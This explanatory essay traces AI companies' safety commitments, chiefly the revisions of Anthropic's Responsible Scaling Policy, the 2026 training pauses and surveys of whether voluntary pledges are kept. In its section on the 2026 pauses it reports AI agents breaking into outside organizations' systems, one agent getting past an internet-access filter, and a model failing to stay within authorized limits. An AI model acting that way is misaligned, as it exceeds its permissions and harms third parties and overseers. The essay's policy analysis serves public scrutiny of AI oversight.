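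Fixing one fault can make another worse. Suppose a monopolist owns a polluting factory. Monopolists produce too little, and factories that pay nothing for their pollution produce too much. Breaking up the monopoly raises output, which fixes the first fault but increases pollution. Estlund gives the everyday example of steak sauce, which is good with steak but not therefore good without it. The theory of the second best shows only that a partial improvement may do harm. It provides no general rule for when this happens, so each case has to be worked out separately.

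In this example with invented figures, developers A and B each add 5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe over some fixed period. The total is 10 points if both continue and 1 point if both pause. If A pauses alone, it removes its own 5 points, but the risk from B rises by an amount *d* because A's safety work and influence are lost. For example, A may no longer produce research that B would have used, or may have less say when governments and companies settle on common practices.

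| What the developers do | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Both continue | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Both pause | 1 |
| A pauses alone | 5 + *d* |
| A pauses alone, if *d* is 2 | 7 |
| A pauses alone, if *d* is 8 | 13 |

Pausing alone lowers the total risk only if 5 + *d* is less than 10, so *d* must be less than 5. The principle "keep total risk near 1" is the same in every row, and only a pause by both developers satisfies it. But if B refuses to pause, A can get the lowest total by pausing if *d* is 2 and continuing if *d* is 8.

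The calculation changes if B might follow A's example. In the bad case, where *d* is 8, let *q* be the probability that B pauses after seeing A do so. If A pauses, the total is 1 with probability *q* and 13 otherwise, for an average of 13 − 12*q*. That is below 10 when *q* is greater than one in four. Hobbes wanted sufficient security before anyone had to go first, but if A's aim is to protect the public, a fairly modest chance of being followed is enough here. A could also announce that it will pause as soon as B does. If each can check on the other, that offer lets them reach a total of 1 without risking 13.

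There are several reasons *d* might be large. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on one of them, that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But *d* could also be small or even negative, because B might slow down with nobody to race against and could no longer copy A's latest advances. Nobody can measure *d* directly, because it compares the actual world with one in which A made the other choice.

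The answer also depends on the safety measure. A developer that moves to SL5 keeps working, though more slowly, so it loses less influence than one that stops, and *d* is probably smaller. But if A's weights are too well guarded, a state that wants a model of a certain capability can steal B's instead. A's security might then achieve little until B matches it, though it makes nothing worse. The case for A going first is strongest when its model is more capable than B's, because a thief can't get an equally capable model from B.

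### Whether a rival's risk excuses one's own

Suppose *d* is 2 and A continues anyway, arguing that B has already made the world dangerous. The total is then 10, when it could have been 7. B is responsible for its own 5 points, but those don't cancel A's. A developer that says its contribution hardly matters compared with everyone else's is in the same position as the people in line behind Bill. If all ten companies in an industry say this, all of the risk comes from contributions that supposedly hardly matter.

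The case where *d* is 8 is harder, because A can say that continuing spares the world 3 points. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George, a chemist who badly needs work, can get a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only the outcome matters, George should take the job. Williams objected that this treats George as just as responsible for what another chemist would do as for what he does himself.

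In favor of Williams's view, A's 5 points come from A's own models and fall on people who never agreed to bear them. Against it, those same people would presumably rather face 10 points than 13, and A would be avoiding harm of its own doing at their expense. If *d* were known to be 8, the second argument seems better. But *d* is a guess about how B would behave in a hypothetical world, while A's 5 points depend on systems that A can examine. A therefore has good reason to demand strong evidence before letting a high estimate of *d* outweigh the harm its own models might do.

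A high *d* would justify developer A in continuing, but not carelessly. If A could cut its own 5 points to 3 at some expense and keep its influence over B, the total would fall from 10 to 8. B's refusal to comply would not excuse A from making that cut.

The moral questions are therefore whether the two developers are jointly required to keep total risk low even though one of them refuses, and whether A should aim for the lowest total or answer first for its own share. Estlund's argument gives a good reason to answer yes to the first. The size of *d* is a factual question. When *d* is below 5, the choice between the total and A's own share does not affect whether A should pause, because pausing reduces both. People who agree on all the moral questions can still give A opposite advice if one thinks *d* is 2 and another thinks 8.

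### Who estimates *d*?

In practice A will estimate its own *d*, and a high estimate lets it keep making money. Hobbes wrote that "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause", since everyone is presumed to act for their own benefit. He would also have ruled out anyone who stood to gain from one side's victory, which here excludes A's investors and most of its staff.

Self-serving estimates can keep the whole industry from pausing. Suppose *d* is really 3 for each developer, but each estimates it at 6. Each concludes that pausing alone would raise the total from 10 to 11, so both continue, although a pause by either one would have lowered the total to 8. Each may sincerely believe that it is the more careful company and that the other would act recklessly without it, but at least one of them must be wrong about being more careful.

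Honest mistakes also do damage. Suppose each of ten developers would lower total risk by pausing alone, but each has an independent one-in-five chance of wrongly concluding that pausing would raise it. The probability that at least one carries on is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The others can then cite a competitor's decision to continue as a reason not to pause.

Outsiders can check whether a developer acts as if it believes its own figure for *d*, even though they can't observe *d* itself. If A believes that *d* is 8, it believes that a pause by both companies would cut the risk from 10 to 1 and that a pause by A alone would raise it to 13. It then has every reason to want a rule that binds them both, to offer B a joint pause, and to pay for inspections that would let each trust the other. A developer that says it can't stop because of its competitors, while lobbying against a law that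 would stop them too, gives outsiders good reason to doubt its estimate.

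## What happened when companies promised to stop if their safeguards fell short?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training and releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, largely because it could not count on its competitors to stop too. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work for weeks anyway, after their models had broken into other organizations' systems.

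### The original rule

The promise was the core of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had gone through nine versions by July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

If a model became able to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have its ASL-3 protections in place or pause. These protections covered both misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI, counts 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks.

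Anthropic's policy made some allowance for competitors from the start. Version 1.0 let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, greatly widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

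METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had recommended an exception of this sort in 2023, on the condition that a company using it tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic never invoked its exception and changed the policy instead.

Some of the early changes added rules and others relaxed them. Version 2.0 created a threshold for models that speed up AI research, but it also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025, the month Anthropic first had to switch on its ASL-3 protections. Under this version, those protections no longer had to stop theft by the company's own skilled insiders. Anthropic argued that a would-be bioterrorist was more likely to trick a model into helping than to obtain stolen weights. The argument is reasonable, but the company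 made it just as the requirement was about to take effect.

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue its own aims. Anthropic (2026) announced on February 10 that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy.

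### What version 3.0 changed

The rewrite divided the policy into things Anthropic would do whatever happened and things it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It also reduced its promise of security against state-backed thieves, roughly SL4 on RAND's scale, to a recommendation for the industry. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic also now requires itself to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its most important internal models as well as those on sale, and to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the roadmap's goals as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments.

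The old promise was conditional too, as defenders of the rewrite can fairly point out, but Williams and Freund notice that the default has changed. Under the old text, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could relax them if it found that others were careless. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if it finds that others are careful, or that it has a clear lead. This matters because a developer usually knows very little about its competitors' safeguards. Without that knowledge, Anthropic had to hold back under the old policy but can continue under the new one.

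Four smaller revisions followed by July. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but did not require it to. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 narrowed the definition of help with new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, mainly redefined the threshold for automated AI research.

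### One row of the table

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a table that lists the company's plans beside its recommendations, with one row for each dangerous capability. The row on automated research became important in November 2026.

A model can cross this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and the trend looks likely to speed up further. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and two years of progress would be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling every researcher's output would probably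 not be enough to double the rate, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

Arranged by subject, the rest of the row reads as follows.

| Concern | What Anthropic plans to do | What every frontier developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and theft | Complete ambitious security research projects; get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them | No user or team, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. This probably takes security around SL4 |
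| Insiders | Keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models | Even malicious staff with the fullest access, up to the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe |
| The models' own aims | Test the models' behavior systematically, partly by studying their internal workings | The models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, even allowing for AI systems having tampered with the evidence |
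| Outside scrutiny | Publish Risk Reports on all this, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert | No separate requirement in this row, though Anthropic says elsewhere that third parties should judge the arguments |

The middle column lists work to be done, and the right-hand column lists results to be achieved. Anthropic could finish all the work and still be unable to make the arguments in the right-hand column. It acknowledges this, writing that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

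An appendix lists what Anthropic will do depending on its competitors. If it has a model past the automated-research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

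This is close to the conditional offer in the earlier calculation, where one developer pauses if the other does. The weakness is that Anthropic itself judges the evidence on whether it has a clear lead and whether its rivals are careful. None of these commitments requires a delay in the most likely situation, a close race with at least one careless competitor. If Anthropic goes ahead in that situation because others are just as dangerous, it must explain itself to the public in its Risk Report, where it has to compare its safeguards with theirs and list what it did to get regulation passed. Both its board and the Trust must approve the report.

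### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite. His own reasons, given in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), have less to do with competition than the company's do. He thinks the old targets damaged the work they were meant to improve.

Karnofsky's evidence is the difference between the targets Anthropic met and those it couldn't. ASL-3 required models that are hard to jailbreak, meaning hard to trick into giving forbidden help. This took cooperation from many parts of the company, including people who were busy with other priorities and had their own ideas about what was dangerous. He believes they cooperated because the policy had made the goal public and the leadership backed it. He is less sure that this work was the best use of everyone's effort.

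Security went less well. Staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 required stopping a skilled engineer who already had access to the weights. Karnofsky thinks that goal was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably already met the standard if it didn't include that goal. The company concentrated on a few measures to protect the weights, such as limiting how fast data could leave its network, and he worries that it neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

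The next levels required protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would need that protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to provide it in time without pausing, potentially for years. He reports that the urgency of the ASL-3 effort disappeared. People could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement didn't take effect soon.

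Meanwhile, the company had to judge whether each new model had crossed the line. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had them could have forced a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to be rid of the pressure.

This is probably his best argument. When a company judges itself, a bigger penalty makes an honest finding less likely. Anthropic addressed this by reducing the penalty, but it could instead have kept the penalty and let an outsider decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

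Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this situation a grey zone and expects companies to spend a long time in it. A developer that paused there would look alarmist, and some competitors would see its absence as an opportunity.

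He concludes that good targets are both ambitious and achievable, and the Roadmap has produced some early evidence for this. In February, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding more jailbreaks internally than all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find them. It was only moderately confident that it would succeed by January 1, 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on October 6, using an automated system. However, the company assessed this result itself, and the old policy had also worked best on jailbreaks. Another goal, which Anthropic met by April, was only to launch some research projects.

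Karnofsky also did not expect any frontier company to pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. If he was right, Anthropic gave up very little by dropping the promise.

### What the critics said

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first. They thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise would have attracted far more attention than publishing a worrying report. They feared people would trust the company's remaining commitments less. Because so many frameworks were modeled on Anthropic's, they also expected other developers to cite the change as a reason to weaken their own, perhaps without adding Risk Reports to compensate.

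They came to accept it after weighing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred an open admission to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

Competition may explain why Anthropic wouldn't stop for years to reach SL4, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't promise to stop if it failed to maintain ASL-3, which it had already achieved and had no plans to give up. Williams and Freund say it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even then. They also suggest less demanding promises it could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

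Other critics rejected the change altogether. In the first long reply to Karnofsky's post, a commenter calls the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". The commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that the company was ready to pause if it couldn't keep out state-backed hackers. The commenter had replied that such security was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the rule before it applied. This is one person's account, but Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that the policy was binding.

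Karnofsky and the commenter agree about what was feasible but disagree about who should bear the consequences of the mistake. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits. He fears that treating every loosening as dishonorable makes people afraid to admit mistakes and reluctant to change what isn't working. The commenter argues that other people had already relied on the promise when they decided how far to trust Anthropic, and that a better policy doesn't undo that.

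Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the rewrite and Anthropic's huge purchases of computing power among the actions he found hard to square with the company's warnings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the list and a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He cited costly steps the company had taken for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and blocking biology questions very aggressively. Those steps are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue, but nobody can use them to predict when it will do so next, which a written rule was supposed to make possible.

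### The exits that competitors had already written

The fear of imitation came somewhat late, because Anthropic's two largest American competitors had already made their own requirements depend on other companies.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI has to confirm that this has really happened, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. (Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI intended to rewrite its safety rules.)

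The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser condition. The company presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt something similar. It can decline to adopt them without announcing the decision or waiting for a rival to do anything in particular.

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these on paper, because a competitor has to act first and OpenAI has to admit publicly that it is responding. But staying safer than the most careless developer could still permit a lot of risk if that developer has almost no safeguards. Anthropic's second version had a similar weakness, and it let the company act earlier, based on a forecast that a rival was about to cross a threshold. So all three companies had reserved the right to do less if others did less, and Version 3.0 made this much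 easier to see.

### The pauses of 2026

Five months after Karnofsky made his prediction, companies began to stop work.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). It then suspended some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

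On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered the systems of three real organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next stoppage was broader and followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Within days the company paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved the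 October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Reuters had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI does not appear to have published when training resumed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report, links to a story on the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so OpenAI was releasing new models again within eight weeks.

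In each of these cases an incident came first, but a written threshold played some part in another decision. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its framework, and Reuters reported that the company had paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. The framework already required safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release. Other work on Astra continued, and OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers on September 3 with its hacking abilities restricted.

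Karnofsky's prediction holds up fairly well as he worded it. Companies did pause alone, but only for weeks, and mostly because something had already gone wrong. He had a much bigger stoppage in mind, because he thought that defending against leading states might take years, whereas fixing a faulty test environment takes weeks. Nobody has yet tried a pause that long, so the summer's pauses provide little evidence about how much one would set a company back.

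OpenAI held back its largest training run and still launched a leading model six days after restarting it. This is some evidence against the claim that any pause would hurt a company too much.

The grey zone helps explain why companies stopped work after incidents but mostly didn't stop because of thresholds. Whether a model could help a terrorist is a matter of judgment, and a company under commercial pressure can go on doubting it for a long time. After a break-in at Hugging Face, companies had much less to argue about. A developer could therefore base a stopping rule on events instead of capabilities. For example, it could promise to suspend a type of training whenever an agent gets into an outside system, until a reviewer has confirmed the repair. Such a rule would be easier to apply honestly, but it would offer little protection against the theft of weights, which may go unnoticed for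 years, and none against a first incident that was itself a catastrophe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the access of employees, that industry and democratic governments together control the pace of development, and that the United States seek cooperation with China. Anthropic promised to adopt only the first proposal on its own, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters of a slowdown, and President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among its opponents.

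### When the old threshold arrived

In November, Anthropic reached roughly the point at which its old policy would have required it to stop.

METR had spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative about risk. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

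METR also reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that, based on the report and the text of the policy, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the line for dramatic acceleration.

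Both documents came out on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic told American regulators in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying it relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself.

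According to Karnofsky, this announcement would have had severe consequences under the old policy. Version 3.0 based its threshold for automated research on the higher of the old policy's two, which required protection against state-backed thieves. Without that protection, Anthropic would have had to pause or invoke its exception. The threshold's definition has since changed, so the comparison is inexact, but the company dropped its promise to pause less than nine months before it would probably have applied.

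The announcement is also some evidence for Karnofsky's theory that companies judge themselves more honestly when honesty has milder consequences. Meeting the threshold now commits Anthropic to the work in the middle column of its table and, when it withholds important parts of a Risk Report on a model past the threshold, to an outside review. It has to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors can show that their models are safe. The evidence isn't strong, because Anthropic had other reasons to be frank. METR had just published its findings, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits.

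The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, condemned Anthropic on November 18 for racing to build AI that can improve itself. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused the company's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improving AI to investors as a competitive advantage, according to Techkoll.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for laws including speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Unlike the 2023 promise, this one specifies no capability, safeguard or test. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to recognize such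 a moment, or to stop when it comes.

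## Do companies keep safety promises that carry no penalty?

Anthropic's promise to pause was specific enough that people could tell when the company dropped it. Most voluntary AI commitments are vaguer, so researchers have to decide what counts as keeping them before they can check whether companies do.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration about the safety of their most powerful AI models. Eight more companies joined in September. Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations covered the same issues. Nobody had the job of checking whether they did, and breaking a promise carried no penalty.

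In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what the 16 companies had published about their conduct by the end of 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no criteria based on the original wording, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. A company earned a point for each criterion its own publications showed it met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and criterion, agreed on 363, and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises.

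The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, did worst with 13%. Scores also varied widely from one promise to another.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
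| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Have people attack the models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated, because companies that made no audio or image models got those points automatically. But the eight companies that made them still averaged 84%, more than the average for any other promise.

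Weight security has two figures because Palantir, a data analytics company, gets no points for it in the study's text but full marks in the table of scores. The average is the lowest of the eight either way. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three criteria, and most of the others met none.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, committed companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without telling anyone. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their security, since the details could help a thief. Some signatories trained few models of their own and had little to guard. Meta was giving away the weights of its main models, and the promise to protect weights covered only proprietary and unreleased ones.

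Secrecy probably isn't the whole explanation, though. At least one company met each of the three criteria on weights, which suggests that companies can describe such protections in general terms without undermining them. For example, Anthropic disclosed an insider threat program, and Microsoft and OpenAI described controls on who could access their weights.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. In other cases, the researchers withheld credit that companies had given themselves. Salesforce counted its bug bounty toward the promise to reward outsiders, but it got no point because it hadn't specified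 that the bounty covered its AI systems.

A high score does not mean that the promise caused the behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's ordinary business practices. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the six highest scores, but they were also among the largest developers and the ones the commitments fit best.

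### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The commitments that 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check, because one was to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies, including at least eight of the 16 signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a framework before signing, so the promise required little new from them. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (called Zhipu when it signed) still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Both were plainly in breach about 16 months after the deadline, and neither faced a formal consequence.

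A company keeps the promise by publishing a framework, however little that framework requires. In the December 2025 assessment, researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, how it measures them, what it does about them, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

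The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best competitor's answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Since other companies had already made these commitments, it is hard to argue that they are infeasible. The difference was largest for governance, where this hypothetical company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit.

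These scores rate written commitments and don't show whether companies carried them out, which the study lists first among its limitations. A company might do more than its framework requires or ignore it altogether. The institute's index lists Anthropic and Meta as having fully implemented most of their frameworks' policies and safeguards, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still implementing theirs. Anthropic's rating comes from its own survey answer, and the institute can't verify what companies tell it.

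Even with full access to a company, it would often be hard to tell whether the company had kept its safety promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can continue development without breaking its promise. Ranking companies by how many promises they had broken would therefore favor those that had promised least.

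### What the AI Safety Index adds

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven outside experts graded them. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Most of these grades rate how safe a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. They also depend heavily on the grading standard. The panel gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, using headings the institute had borrowed from SaferAI. SaferAI itself gave an earlier version of the framework about a third of the available marks.

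The index records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

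In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But their support depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company committed to going first. In effect, the companies replaced unilateral commitments with industry-wide recommendations.

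The index has almost nothing on the security of model weights. The Future of Life Institute says it couldn't assess this because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. So neither of the two broad surveys of company conduct shows whether companies keep promises that carry no penalty in the running example, a developer's duty to keep its weights from foreign states.

### The White House Accord

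On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term the administration now uses for AI.) As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it, the accord has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
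2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

On paper, six of the most powerful companies in AI accepted these duties "regardless of whether this is required of companies", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They added that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

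The accord creates no legal requirement and sets no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor and, until the signatories agree on standards, largely decide what the audit should look for.

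Some of the gaps have since narrowed, but two months after the signing, the signatories had together produced mainly a timetable. On December 3, the administration's AI task force met with the companies and announced dates for several steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

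Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies making them, and open to public verification. The accord is more precise than the 2023 promises because it commits companies to having an auditor by January 1. It does less well on public verification, since the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The public could learn that an audit took place without learning what it found.

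### What could hold a promise in place

Even if no court or regulator will punish a company for breaking a promise, other people might. Customers can leave, employees can resign or speak out, insurers can raise premiums, and investors can sell their shares. A company may also care about its reputation for its own sake. Some evidence exists about three of these five pressures, and very little about the other two.

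Public rankings work mainly through reputation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites earlier research in which companies often responded to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affected hiring or their dealings with regulators. Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place in the latest index after it published a more detailed framework is consistent with this. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, didn't return the institute's survey. A ranking also puts little pressure on the company already at the top, and Anthropic still came first after weakening the best-known promise in the industry.

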